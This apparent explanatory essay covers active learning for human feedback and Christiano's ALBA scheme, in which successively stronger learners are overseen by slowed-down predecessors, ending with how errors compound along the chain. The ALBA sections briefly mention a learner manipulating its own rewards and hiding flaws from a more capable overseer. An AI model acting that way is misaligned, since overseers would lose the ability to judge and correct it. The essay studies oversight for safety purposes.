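# Learning human judgement from few labels: active learning combined with a chain of successively stronger reinforcement learners

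## What human judgement costs, and how choosing the questions helps

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, gets a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of it. In chess the rules of the game determine the reward, but no rule does so for a system that summarises books or decides when to interrupt somebody, so the reward has to come from human judgement, which is slow and expensive. In 2016 Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a way to train very capable systems with very little human judgement. His proposal combines active learning, in which an algorithm picks the cases that people judge, with a chain of systems, each of which helps to train a stronger one.

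The learner is the system in training. The overseer scores the learner's behaviour, and can be a person, a model, or a person working with a model's help. Each judgement the overseer supplies is a label, and a human label is one that comes from a person. A label can be a score or a choice of the better of two outputs, called a comparison.

### Why nobody can judge every decision

Labelling ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million photographs in 22,000 categories, took 48,940 paid annotators in 167 countries and more than two years (Zhu, 2023, *Interactive Machine Learning*). These labels were easy to give, since most people can name the object in a photograph at a glance. Christiano, discussing harder judgements, told Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, that a person could need several hours to properly evaluate a decision the machine made in one second. If a learner makes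 a million decisions during training, judging them all at three hours each would keep 1,500 people busy for a year. Even at one minute each, it would take one person about eight years.

Feedback on a learner's behaviour is harder to reuse than image labels. People had to label ImageNet only once, and researchers could then train any number of classifiers on it. Arbital's essay *Efficient feedback* illustrates the difficulty with a system that answers questions. If people score one system's answers, the scores are of little use for training another system that produces different answers. They become outdated even for the first system, because its answers change as it learns. When a learner acts in a complicated environment, its actions also determine which situations it meets. People therefore have to provide new labels for every new learner, and several times during the training of each.

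The standard solution is to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict how the overseer would judge an output, and to use its predictions as the reward. Once trained, it can score a million outputs at almost no cost, and people need to supply only enough labels to train it and keep it up to date. Arbital gives a reason to train it on comparisons rather than scores, which is that the scale of scores needs constant adjustment as the learner improves. An answer that deserves eight out of ten from a beginner may deserve four from an expert, whereas "this one is better than that one" keeps its meaning.

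To turn comparisons into a reward one needs an assumption about how people choose. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, let the probability that a person prefers output A to output B depend only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B). If the dependence takes the logistic form, the result is the Bradley-Terry model, a common choice:

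P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the person chooses A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and training changes the rewards only a little. If the person chooses B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training lowers A's reward and raises B's.

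The formula treats a group of people with different tastes as one person whose answers sometimes vary. It also implies that when two outputs are equally good, each answer is equally likely to favour either one, however many people one asks. Both points matter when deciding which pairs to ask about.

### Ten questions instead of a thousand

Suppose a person accepts summaries up to a certain length and rejects all longer ones, and a learner has to find the cut-off. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* uses this problem, a threshold on a line, to show how much a learner can gain by choosing its questions. Let ε be the share of cases the learner may still get wrong at the end.

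If the learner collects labels for randomly chosen summaries, it can only narrow the cut-off to somewhere between the longest summary accepted so far and the shortest one rejected. Shrinking that gap to a share ε of all cases takes about 1/ε labels, or roughly 1,000 for ε = 0.001.

Now suppose the learner has the same 1,000 summaries without labels and sorts them by length. The missing labels must form a run of acceptances followed by a run of rejections. The person first labels the 500th summary. If they accept it, the cut-off lies higher up, and they label the 750th next; if not, they label the 250th. Each label halves the possible positions of the cut-off, so the learner needs about log2(1/ε) labels, or ten for ε = 0.001. It still needs a thousand summaries, but unlabelled summaries are easy to obtain.

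This is the best case, and the saving can vanish even when every label is correct. Dasgupta also considers points spread around a circle, with 1/ε separate arcs that each hold a share ε of the points. The right label is "accept" everywhere except in one of these arcs, and the learner does not know which. A question about a point in one arc rules out only that arc, so with ε = 0.001 the learner has to try about 500 arcs for an even chance of finding the bad one. Once it has an example of each label, bisection quickly finds the edges. A circle is a very simple case, but I think it has a practical lesson for oversight: if a learner behaves well except in one rare kind of situation, choosing the questions carefully helps little until someone has found an instance of that situation.

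### What noise does to the saving

Bisection is fragile because one wrong answer to the first question discards the half of the line that contains the cut-off, and later correct answers do not bring it back. If each label has the same modest chance of being wrong, say one in four, and the errors are independent, the remedy is to put each question to several people and take the majority answer. Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, showed that the exponential saving in labels remains under this kind of noise.

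The saving from choosing questions disappears when labels are close to a coin flip. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, reduce the problem to a single case, which people accept with a probability of either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. The learner has to find out which, and with only one case it has no questions to choose between. The average of n labels typically differs from the true probability by 1/(2√n). If ε = 0.01, it takes 2,500 labels to reduce that error to 0.01, which is as large as the bias the learner is trying to detect, and a reliable answer takes several times more. In general, the number of labels needed grows as 1/ε² for both active and passive learners.

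Let η be the error rate of the best rule the learner could choose, and let the learner aim for an error rate of at most η + ε. Kääriäinen proved that, for some distributions of cases, any active learner needs about η²/ε² labels. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, raised this bound to dη²/ε², up to a constant factor. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the learner's possible rules can label in every combination, which measures how flexible that set of rules is. If the cases to label are chosen at random, the corresponding bound is dη/ε². On such problems, active learning can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most about 1/η.

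With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, and leaving out d and the constants, the bounds are 10,000 labels for the active learner and 100,000 for the passive one. Without noise, the figures were 10 and 1,000. The proof uses one very common case with an obvious label and other cases whose labels are close to coin flips. The active learner's remaining saving comes only from not asking about the obvious case repeatedly. For a less demanding target, such as ε equal to half of η, the active learner's bound falls to a small multiple of d.

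Kääriäinen found that the number of labels needed can rise to 1/ε² even when the labels are perfect, if the learner cannot represent the true rule. A reward model of limited size surely cannot represent human judgement exactly. But Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that, for every set of rules, the main term in the number of labels is smaller for active learning than for passive learning by a factor proportional to η.

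Savings in practice are closer to this second picture than to bisection. Beygelzimer and colleagues wrote an algorithm that requests a label with a probability that depends on how much the remaining candidate rules disagree about the case. A label that had a one in ten chance of being requested counts ten times, which corrects for the uneven choice of cases. The algorithm told handwritten 3s from 5s about as well as a learner with all the labels, but used less than a third of them. On five standard datasets, a simpler version used between 40% and 82% of the labels, and its error rates were sometimes slightly lower and sometimes slightly higher than with all the labels.

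The learner might do better to skip cases whose labels are nearly coin flips, since they take so many labels to decide. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy let it abstain for a loss of, for example, 0.49 per case, just under the 0.5 that a random guess loses on average. In their one-case example, the learner abstains at once and needs no labels. More generally, abstention restores the exponential saving for thresholds on a line, whatever the noise. Somebody else must then decide the cases on which the learner abstains. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) adds an algorithm guaranteed to abstain only where the labels are close to a fair coin. The algorithm also avoids "noise-seeking", the tendency of active learners to use their questions on cases that no label will settle.

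### Divided people and ignorant models

A prediction of 0.5 can mean that people are divided about the case, or that the model has not yet learned what people think of it, and more labels help only if it is the second. Asking wherever the model's prediction is nearest to 0.5 is a natural rule for choosing questions, but it can easily lead to noise-seeking.

One way to tell the two apart is to train an ensemble, which is several models that learn the same task from different random starting points or different samples of the labels. For example, three models might each predict the probability that a person will approve of an output. For one output they predict 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and for another 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The mean is 0.5 both times, but the predictions differ only for the second output.

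Suppose the three models start with equal credence. If the person approves the first output, the credences stay equal and the weighted mean prediction stays at 0.5, because approval was equally probable under every model. If the person approves the second output, where approval was nine times as probable under the third model as under the first, Bayes' rule changes the credences to 7%, 33% and 60%, and the weighted mean prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.71.

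Houlsby and colleagues turned this into a general measure in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), under the name Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty:

value of a label = entropy of the mean prediction − mean entropy of the individual predictions

For the predictions 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, both terms are 1 bit, so the value is zero. For 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the first term is still 1 bit, but the individual entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47, which average 0.65, so the value is about 0.35 bits. The value is highest when the models make confident predictions that contradict one another. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which used the measure to choose galaxy images for labelling, describes this as confident disagreement.

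The measure detects gaps in the models' training only when they lead the models to disagree. Three models with the same gap may all predict 0.5 on a question where people agree, or may all be confidently wrong, and the measure then puts the value of a label at or near zero. Whether people count as divided also depends on what the models can observe. If half of all people like brief answers and half like long ones, a model with no information about the reader can predict that reader's preference no better than chance. With information about who the reader is, the model can learn to predict much of the division.

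Ji and colleagues tried selective questioning on a language model, using the model's own uncertainty instead of an ensemble. Their algorithm requests a comparison only when the model's prediction of which of two answers people would prefer is uncertain. Otherwise it trains on that prediction, so a confident mistake goes uncorrected. On a dataset of about 62,000 entries, the algorithm used roughly half of the labels, a reduction in line with the older experiments. The resulting model scored 0.35% higher on a set of standard tests than one trained on all the labels. For a simplified version of the problem, they also proved that the number of questions need not grow with the length of training. It does grow as 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap in reward between the best answer and any worse one, so near-ties require many questions here too.

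### The phone call

In 2016 Christiano gave the example of a phone that alerts its owner to a calendar event during a call. The phone has never done anything comparable and cannot predict whether the alert was welcome, so it sends a record of the decision to an evaluator at the company that made the software. The evaluator studies the record, asks the owner how he felt about the interruption, and decides whether the alert was a good idea. The phone learns from the verdict when to interrupt in future. Nobody needs to look at the thousands of routine alerts, so people can spend their time on what Christiano called "the machine's most interesting and informative decisions".

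All of this assumes that the evaluator, given enough time, reaches the right verdict. That is reasonable for the phone of 2016, but Christiano also supposed a phone that understands the consequences of interruptions much better than its owner does. The owner may truthfully say that an alert annoyed him, even though it may have saved him from a much worse afternoon. Kumar gives a similar example from chess, in which a person who has not mastered the game criticises a computer's move and realises only later that it was right. A few hours of study might let an amateur work through the alternatives to a somewhat better player's move, but might not be enough to do the same for a far stronger player's.

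Ten amateurs are likely to misjudge a deep move in the same way, so a majority vote will not correct their error as it would the noise in the threshold problem. An ensemble trained on their labels will also agree on the mistake, so a learner that selects questions by disagreement will not query that move again. Choosing the questions well reduces how often people have to judge, but it does not help a person who cannot judge the selected case.

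## Christiano's 2016 proposal: each learner helps to train the next

A person who cannot judge a decision alone may be able to judge it with help. In December 2014 Christiano suggested getting that help from the system being trained, an idea he called approval-directed bootstrapping. In his example a person, Hugh, rates the actions that a learner, Arthur, proposes. Hugh can ask Arthur questions while deciding on a rating. Arthur's answers are also actions, so Hugh can rate them, again with Arthur's help. Arthur is a poor assistant at first, but its advice improves as it learns from the ratings, which helps Hugh give better ratings. Hugh rates only a random sample of the actions, and a model trained on his ratings predicts his ratings of the rest.

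The proposal relies on the claim that a weak system with plenty of time can oversee a slightly stronger one. Christiano wrote in *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a more detailed version of the proposal on Arbital, that as far as he knew nobody had studied this kind of bootstrapping.

That version also has a way to choose what people judge. One learner, A, proposes an action, and 99% of the time the system carries it out. In the other 1% of cases, a second learner, B, may challenge the proposal. If B lets it pass, the system carries out the action and B scores 0. If B challenges it, a person decides whether the proposal was good and whether the challenge was appropriate. A scores +1 or −1 on the first judgement, and B scores +1 or −1 on the second. While judging, the person can start more copies of the whole system to look for faults in the proposal, and B may challenge anything these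 copies do.

Out of 100,000 actions, B sees about 1,000. If it challenges one in twenty of those, the person judges 50. B has a reason to be selective because, if the person will approve of a challenge with probability q, B's average score for challenging is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. This is more than the 0 for silence only when q is above one half.

### Fast learners and slow overseers

In February 2016 Christiano turned the idea into an explicit scheme named ALBA, which replaces Arthur with a series of separate learners, each somewhat more capable than the last. One reason to separate them is that a learner that advises its own judge could end up manipulating its rewards, which would then encourage more manipulation. Separate learners also make it easier to ensure that capability rises gradually, though Christiano later thought a single learner more practical. Training all of them need not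 take much longer than training one. If each learner takes a fifth as long to train as its successor, the earlier ones together add only a quarter to the training time of the last.

ALBA alternates between fast learners, A1, A2 and so on, and slow overseers, B0, B1 and so on:

- B0 is a person.
- An is a fast learner trained on rewards from B(n−1).
- Bn is An working slowly, in many steps and with external memory.

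Christiano's code for the scheme, *alba*, published on GitHub under the name paulfchristiano, makes "working slowly" concrete. A system receives a message and can use a few commands to view part of it, reply to it, or ask a question, which starts a new copy of the system to answer it. Messages refer to other messages by number, so a copy can work on a small piece of a long record and pass on a pointer to the rest. This splits a long job into many short ones, each of which the fast learner should be able to do.

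The code describes the scheme precisely but does not make it work, because it uses stand-ins for the powerful learning algorithms the scheme would need. Its documentation describes "deal-breaking problems" that would leave a powerful system misaligned. One version does run, with a "learner" that stores the overseer's answers and queries the overseer again in every new situation. It never generalises between situations, so it saves labels only when exactly the same question comes up twice.

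The phone that interrupts a call can illustrate two rounds of the scheme. In the first round, B0 is the evaluator at the software company, who scores some of the decisions made by A1, a small model that handles simple alerts. Once trained, A1 can guess in a fraction of a second whether the owner would welcome an ordinary alert, but it guesses poorly about unusual ones.

B1 is A1 with, say, an hour for each question. To decide whether an alert was a good idea, B1 sends smaller questions to copies of A1: how important the call was, when the owner had to leave for the appointment, and whether a message after the call would have come early enough. B1 stores their answers, uses them to choose further questions, and reaches a verdict.

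In the second round, B1 takes the evaluator's place and scores some of the decisions of A2, a larger model that can also delay an alert or suggest moving the appointment. A2 learns to quickly reach the kind of verdict that takes B1 an hour. When A2 also gets an hour, it becomes B2, which can then score the decisions of A3, a still more capable model.

The fast learners keep the computation this requires from growing exponentially. Suppose that working slowly means calling a system 1,000 times, so B1 makes 1,000 calls to A1. If B2 made 1,000 calls to B1, it would need a million calls to A1, and B5 would need 10^15. Because A2 has learned to answer in a single call, B2 needs only 1,000 calls to A2.

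Christiano later called the slow step amplification and the training step distillation, and the scheme became known as iterated distillation and amplification. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go without human games, alternates between similar steps. A neural network quickly suggests good moves, a search runs the network many times to find better ones, and the network then learns to predict the moves that the search chose. The analogy is incomplete because the rules of Go determine who has won, so problems in AlphaGo Zero's training show up as lost games. There is no such result against which to check a chain of judges.

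The later form also gives people more to do. *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), the slides of a talk, describes a process in which an expert trains a weak agent, the two then think together for longer to find better decisions, and both steps repeat. Each overseer is a person assisted by many copies of the latest learner, whereas an ALBA overseer can work without a person most of the time.

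### A weaker system with more time

Kumar's September 2016 account of the proposal seems to contradict ALBA. Kumar describes a less capable System 1 evaluating a more capable System 2, which people then use to train System 3. ALBA requires an overseer more capable than the learner it judges.

The contradiction disappears when we account for how long each system has to decide. System 1 corresponds to A1 and System 2 to A2. If each has a second, A2 decides better. But A1 has an hour to judge A2's one-second decision. A1 with an hour is B1, which should be better than A2.

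Christiano used "capacity" informally to mean how capable a system is. Its builders can limit capacity through, for example, the size of the model or the length of its training. As an illustration, suppose the person has a capacity of 10 and A1 has a capacity of 8. Working slowly raises A1 to 12, and this slower version of A1 is B1. A2 can then have a capacity of 11, which working slowly might raise to 15. A2 is stronger than A1 and the unaided person but weaker than its overseer. Real capabilities do not fit on a single scale, and Christiano expected that one system would often be better than another at some tasks and worse at others.

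Each learner is stronger than the last only if working slowly adds more capacity than training loses. In the example, working slowly adds 4 to A1's capacity and training loses 1, so A2 falls 1 short of B1. Without the slow step, each learner would be somewhat weaker than the one before, because it can acquire only skills that its overseer can judge and that the learning algorithm can learn.

Systems at every level also have to get better with more time. If those at capacity 20 do not, the chain stops there. More time may not always make up for less ability. Many hard questions can be split into easier ones, but some skills are harder to divide. Arbital gives the example of a learner that flies a drone. Training it on how well it flies is much easier than building a system that can explain to a person why a particular motor command was right. Without an explanation, an overseer with an hour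 may judge the command no better than one with a second.

### Two lemmas and an induction

A system is aligned, in the sense used here, if it tries to do what the person overseeing it wants. Christiano's argument that every system in the chain is aligned uses two claims. He called them lemmas, though he had not proved them:

- Bootstrapping lemma: if An is aligned, then Bn is also aligned, and it is more capable than A(n+1).
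- Oversight lemma: if B(n−1) is aligned and more capable than An, then training on its rewards makes An aligned.

The induction starts from the person, B0, who is aligned by definition. A1 is less capable than the person, so it is aligned by the oversight lemma. By the bootstrapping lemma, B1 is then aligned and more capable than A2. The oversight lemma then applies to A2 and the bootstrapping lemma to B2, and so on up the chain. Only the first learner, A1, has to be less capable than the person.

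The argument for the bootstrapping lemma is that Bn consists of many steps, each a decision by An. If An tries to help at every step, the whole process should help too, and its extra time should give it the lead in capability that it needs. The argument for the oversight lemma is that a more capable overseer can recognise behaviour it does not want and give it a low reward, so An gets the most reward by doing what the overseer wants. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a more capable overseer may still miss a flaw that a learner has hidden.

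The induction also needs its claims to hold almost without exception. If each system is aligned only with high probability, the chance of failure may grow with every step. The learner must also stay aligned in situations that never came up in training. For example, an A2 trained on calls and appointments might have to deal with a medical emergency. A2 could handle it badly without breaking the argument, which fails only if A2 starts working against its owner. Christiano regarded this kind of robustness as the largest technical uncertainty in the plan. In March 2017 he gave a chance of perhaps as high as 50% that the basic strategy could eventually train aligned learners as capable as the best of their kind. That estimate was for learners that acquire their behaviour purely by trial and error. He expected systems that also plan ahead extensively to be an obstacle.

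### Where the human labels go

People directly oversee only A1. From A2 onwards a machine supplies the rewards, though it may still consult people. A later overseer can treat asking a person as one of its possible actions and learn when to do it, much as the phone learned when to interrupt its owner. The overseer should earn a reward if the answer improves its verdict, and a penalty if the question wastes someone's time. This works only to the extent that the overseer can tell what it does not know.

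If ten learners in a chain each trained for 100,000 episodes, or complete attempts at a task, people would have to supply a million labels to judge every episode. If each learner needed rewards in only 500 of its episodes, people would supply 5,000 labels to judge all ten learners, or 500 to judge A1 alone. Machine overseers would then make the 4,500 judgements for the other nine learners. If they consulted a person in 2% of those judgements, that would add 90 consultations, many of them about a small part of a case.

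In the later form of the scheme, a person works with assistants on every judgement, so the number of judgements involving a person goes back up to 5,000. At an hour each, these take 5,000 hours, compared with roughly 500 for ALBA. The extra hours give people more involvement in the later judgements and more control over them.

### Why the machine's judgements have to be rare too

Each learner in this example learns from rewards in only 500 of 100,000 episodes. Christiano called learning under these conditions semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The learner acts in every episode but finds out its reward in only some, either at random or on request. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the term for a related problem in robotics, in which a robot has rewards in a few settings but must also succeed in many others where nobody can measure them.

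To compare algorithms, Christiano proposed a simple measure of cost:

cost = N + 1000F

Here N is the number of episodes and F is the number in which the learner sees its reward, so one judgement adds as much to the total as 1,000 episodes. For 100,000 episodes, the total is 100.1 million if the overseer judges all of them and 600,000, about 167 times lower, if it judges 500.

This is a real saving only if the learner ends up equally good. A learner that ignored its 99,500 unlabelled episodes would have only 500 to learn from, so the saving depends on what it can learn from episodes without a reward. It can use them to learn how its surroundings respond to its actions, which it needs to know whatever the rewards are. It can also train a reward model on the 500 labelled episodes and use the model's predictions in the rest.

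How many labels a learner can afford depends on the relative costs of learning and judging. Let L be the cost of a learning step, J the cost of a judgement, and f the share of rounds in which the overseer judges. The average cost of a round is then L + fJ. Judging costs as much as learning when f = L/J, and more when f is higher. Christiano's rule was therefore that the affordable share is about L/J. With L = 1 and J = 1,000, this is one round in a thousand, or 100 labels in 100,000 episodes, which doubles the cost of training. With 500 labels over the same number of episodes, judgements make up five sixths of the total cost.

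Christiano hoped to less than double the cost of training. In 2017 he gave an example in which the overseer judges one round in 10,000 and each judgement costs 1,000 times as much as a round, so the judgements add 10% to the cost of training. Making the learning itself reliable adds another 10%, and he said he would be happy with the total of 20%.

The chain saves human labour, since from A2 onwards no person needs to spend an hour on each judgement, but the learner at every link still has to learn from few rewards. B1, which replaces the person as judge, has to be more capable than A2, and it gets its lead by working through many steps. If it takes 1,000 steps, one judgement uses roughly as much computation as 1,000 of A2's own decisions. Cheaper computers do not change this ratio, because they lower the cost of learning and judging together. A faster B1 could supply more labels, but it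 would lose some of its lead over the learner. Christiano's 2017 list of unsolved problems accordingly included semi-supervised learning.

### Paying to see the reward

A learner that can ask to see its reward has to decide when asking is worthwhile. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, defined this problem formally. At every step the agent chooses an action and whether to observe the reward. The agent aims to maximise its total reward minus a fixed amount c for each observation. Rewards it doesn't observe still count towards the total, so an unobserved mistake still lowers it.

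The simplest case is a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a few options with unknown average rewards. The best strategy is to ask for the reward for a while and then never again. If asking is not worthwhile in one round, the agent learns nothing and faces the same decision in the next round, with less time left to use the information. This reasoning assumes that the options stay the same. It may be worthwhile for a phone that keeps encountering new kinds of situations to start asking again.

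The problem becomes measurably harder when observing a reward carries a penalty. If two options differ by a gap Δ in average reward, telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit problem, the agent loses only Δ each time it observes the worse option, so it loses about 1/Δ in total while finding the better one. If it chooses the worse option for all n rounds, it loses nΔ. In the worst case these two losses are equal, which happens when Δ is 1/√n, and the loss is then about √n.

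If every observation also adds c to the loss, telling the options apart adds about c/Δ². This equals nΔ when Δ is the cube root of c/n, and the loss then grows as n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). For a million rounds and c = 1, ignoring constants, the loss rises from about 1,000 to about 10,000. The agent makes about 10,000 observations, or 1% of the rounds. For a billion rounds the share falls to 0.1%, so even in the worst case, longer training needs labels for a smaller share of rounds.

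A similar calculation applies when the number of labels is fixed in advance. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) considers a system that chooses between several language models and receives feedback on only m of T rounds. The bound on its loss is √(T/m) times what it would be with feedback on every round, so feedback on one round in a hundred makes the bound ten times as high.

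The value of one more label is hard to estimate because a single observation rarely changes which option looks best. An agent that considers only the next label will therefore usually assign it no value and stop too soon. Krueger and colleagues instead estimated how many observations in a row it would take to change the agent's preferred option. Their agent multiplies that number by c, the price of a label, and keeps requesting labels as long as the result is smaller than a set multiple of the loss it expects from committing now. In simulations, the rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it handled changes in the price better than the others.

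When an agent's actions lead to new situations, it also has to consider whether knowing a reward could affect any decision. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so a player gains nothing by learning how good that position is. Krueger and colleagues built a small test environment where a long corridor ends in a fork. Only the two states after the fork are worth asking about, since the agent has to pass through all the others. Algorithms that estimated the value of each reward separately did better there than algorithms that treated all states alike, but they asked too often and did worse in another environment, a chain of states with a reward only at the end.

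This supplements the disagreement measure from active learning, because the most informative question about human judgement is not always the most useful one for training a learner. For example, an ensemble might disagree strongly about the rewards in the corridor. The measure would then select questions about those rewards, even though the answers could not change what the agent does.

### Agents that never ask

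*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) showed that the usual ways of making a learner explore fail completely once it must pay to see rewards. One common method adds a bonus to uncertain rewards and acts as if these optimistic values were true. Another, Thompson sampling, picks one possible world at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if that world were real. Both treat the rewards as already known, so the learner has no reason to pay to see them. A learner that estimates the value of each action from experience also fails. Taking an action and paying to see its reward always earns c less than taking the same action without paying, so the learner learns to stop paying altogether.

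Schulze and Evans treated the agent's beliefs as part of its situation, so that it could plan how to improve them. They started with an existing algorithm that simulates many possible futures and chooses the action with the best average result. This algorithm asked for labels far too rarely. A label helps only if the agent later uses what it has learned, and the simulated agent mostly did not, so asking looked pointless. The real agent therefore collected few observations, and the simulated agent had only these to learn from. In the improved version, BAMCP++, the simulated agent also learns from the rewards it observes within the simulation.

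They tested both algorithms on two options that pay out 20% and 80% of the time, with a cost of 0.5 per observation. Over 30 trials, always choosing the better option earns 24 on average and choosing at random earns 15. Three observations would cost 1.5, so a good agent should reach about 22.5. BAMCP++ came close to this standard for most lengths of the experiment. The original algorithm made almost no observations when it had 30 trials, and overall it did little better than choosing at random.

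On 25 randomly generated problems with five states and three actions each, BAMCP++ earned 60.2 on average, while a simple rule that asks to see the reward on the first few visits to each state and action earned 55.7. In environments with a single fork, BAMCP++ won all four comparisons over 30 episodes, but the simple rule won all four over 50. In the hardest of these environments, which had ten states, the rule earned 42.9 over 50 episodes and BAMCP++ earned 32.9. BAMCP++ ran the same number of simulations for each step, although planning over 250 steps needs far more than planning over a few. If BAMCP++ already loses to a simple rule with ten states, it will be hard for it to keep an advantage over simpler methods on a problem as large as a phone assistant.

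### Rewards that nobody can observe

Both of these papers assume that an agent can see any reward if it accepts a penalty for asking. However, overseers are not always available, and some outcomes are impossible to observe. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study a more general problem in which a "monitor" determines whether the agent sees its reward. The monitor could be a human supervisor who goes home in the evening. The agent's task then stays the same, but the agent no longer finds out how well it is doing. The agent can often influence whether it sees its reward, for instance by working where the supervisor can see it.

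Their algorithm at first explores optimistically by adding a bonus to uncertain rewards, and this bonus shrinks as observations accumulate. If a reward could never be observed, its bonus would never shrink and the agent would keep trying to get it. The algorithm therefore assumes that rewards it has not yet seen are as low as possible. Because this assumption alone would discourage exploration, a separate part of the algorithm makes the agent try such actions often enough to find out whether their rewards are observable. The agent eventually avoids any action whose reward always stays hidden, even if that action would have been the best one.

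Kazemipour and colleagues proved the first bound on how much experience such an agent needs. Their algorithm learned faster than its predecessor in about four dozen small test problems. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) replaces the separate estimate for each state with a learned reward model, so the approach can also work in larger environments.

For a chain of learners, assuming the worst about decisions that the overseer cannot judge would be cautious. But it could discourage a new learner from the decisions in which it surpasses its predecessors, since these may be among the hardest to judge. The theory also requires a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing, so it covers cases where the overseer gives no judgement but not cases where the judgement is wrong.

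### Few labels in recent experiments

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, start from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour without rewards. An algorithm chooses a few records to label, a reward model fills in the rest, and a learner then trains on the whole collection. For a simplified class of problems, they bound how far the result falls short of the best possible behaviour:

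shortfall ≤ error from the recorded data + a multiple of the reward model's uncertainty where the best behaviour goes

The uncertainty is a root mean square over the situations that the best behaviour would visit. New labels can reduce only this uncertainty, because they cannot improve the recordings. Labels for situations that good behaviour never reaches therefore help little. This generalises the point about the corridor and the fork.

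Since nobody knows the best behaviour in advance, the algorithm uses the current learner's estimate of which situations are valuable. It requests labels for uncertain cases that lead towards those situations, then updates the estimate after each label. In experiments across several kinds of task, learners trained with few labels did almost as well as learners trained with all rewards. The method could miss a valuable region that the current reward model rates poorly, because it would request few labels for cases that lead there.

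Experiments with language models have tested learning from few rewards on a larger scale. In *TraPO* (2025), a model trained on reasoning problems with the correct answers to only 10% of them performed nearly as well as it did with all the answers. *MemReward* (2026) used true rewards for 20% of a model's attempts and predicted rewards for the rest from how similar they were to the labelled attempts. Two models of different sizes reached 96.6% and 97.3% of the performance they achieved with true rewards for every attempt.

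In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let the algorithm choose which problems to get answers for. They first trained models without giving them any correct answers. The model produced several solutions to each problem, and the training treated the most common answer as correct. This resembles a very simple slow overseer, since the model spends more time on a question to get a better answer than a single attempt would give. Performance improved briefly and then collapsed. The majority answers became less accurate during training because the model was learning from its own mistakes. When the researchers removed the wrong majority answers, training remained stable.

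Some of these mistakes do much more damage than others. Suppose the model answers 7, 7, 7 and 5, and the training method treats 7 as correct. It gives each 7 a reward of 1 and the 5 a reward of 0, then standardises the rewards within the group, so each 7 receives a weight of 0.58 and the 5 a weight of −1.73. If the true answer is 5, all these weights have the wrong sign, and their distance from the correct weights is 4. If none of the four answers is correct, the correct weights are all zero and the distance is 2. If 7 is correct, the distance is zero and a label would not change the weights.

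Wang and colleagues used this distance as the value of a label. Because it can't be calculated until the true answer is known, they trained one classifier to predict whether the majority answer is correct and another to predict the distance if it is wrong. Their algorithm keeps the majority answers that look reliable, requests true answers where the predicted distance is large, and drops the remaining problems. With true answers for 20% of the problems, it consistently beat training on majority answers alone and came much closer to the performance of training on all the true answers. The true answers were known solutions to mathematical and logical problems, whereas a learner in Christiano's chain would have to obtain another learner's judgement.

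## How small errors could multiply along the chain

When one learner's judgements replace a person's in training the next learner, any mistakes in those judgements count as correct answers. Christiano warned of this under the heading "Robust hierarchical active learning" when he proposed ALBA. A failure too rare to matter in the first learner can become common a few generations later, because each slow overseer consults a fast learner many times and any of those consultations can go wrong.

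### From one in a million to one in six

Let d be the share of questions that A1 answers badly, and let B1 consult A1 k times before it reaches a verdict. Assume that a single bad answer spoils the verdict. The chance that at least one of the k answers is bad can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so B1's error rate is at most kd. A2 learns to reproduce B1's verdicts, including the wrong ones, and therefore has an error rate of about kd itself. B2 consults A2 k times, which raises the limit to k²d. After n levels:

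error rate of Bn ≤ k^n × d

If k = 20 and d is one in a million, the limit is 0.002% for B1, 0.04% for B2, 0.8% for B3 and 16% for B4. For B5 it exceeds 100%, so it no longer constrains the error rate. If the errors were independent, B5 would be wrong about 96% of the time. With 1,000 consultations per verdict, as in the earlier example of working slowly, the limit reaches 100% at B2.

The earliest errors add most to the final error rate because they are multiplied at the most levels. If every later learner added its own one-in-a-million error rate during training, the limit on B4's error rate would rise only from 16% to 16.8%. A1 would have to fail less than once in 10^15 questions to keep the limit on B10's error rate below 1%.

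Random checking can't realistically confirm an error rate that low. If 500 randomly chosen answers contain no mistakes, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 0.6%. With 20 consultations per verdict, the upper bound on the error rate is then 12% for B1 and more than 100% for B2.

### When the bound is too pessimistic

Many of the bad answers won't change the verdict. If B1 slightly misjudges how important a phone call was, it may still conclude correctly that the alert could wait. Let s be the share of bad answers that make the verdict wrong. Errors then grow by a factor of sk per level, so with k = 20 they stop growing once s falls to 1/20. An overseer that detects contradictions between answers lowers s.

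Errors can also overlap. If one confusing case makes all 20 consultations fail together, B1's error rate is d and not 20d.

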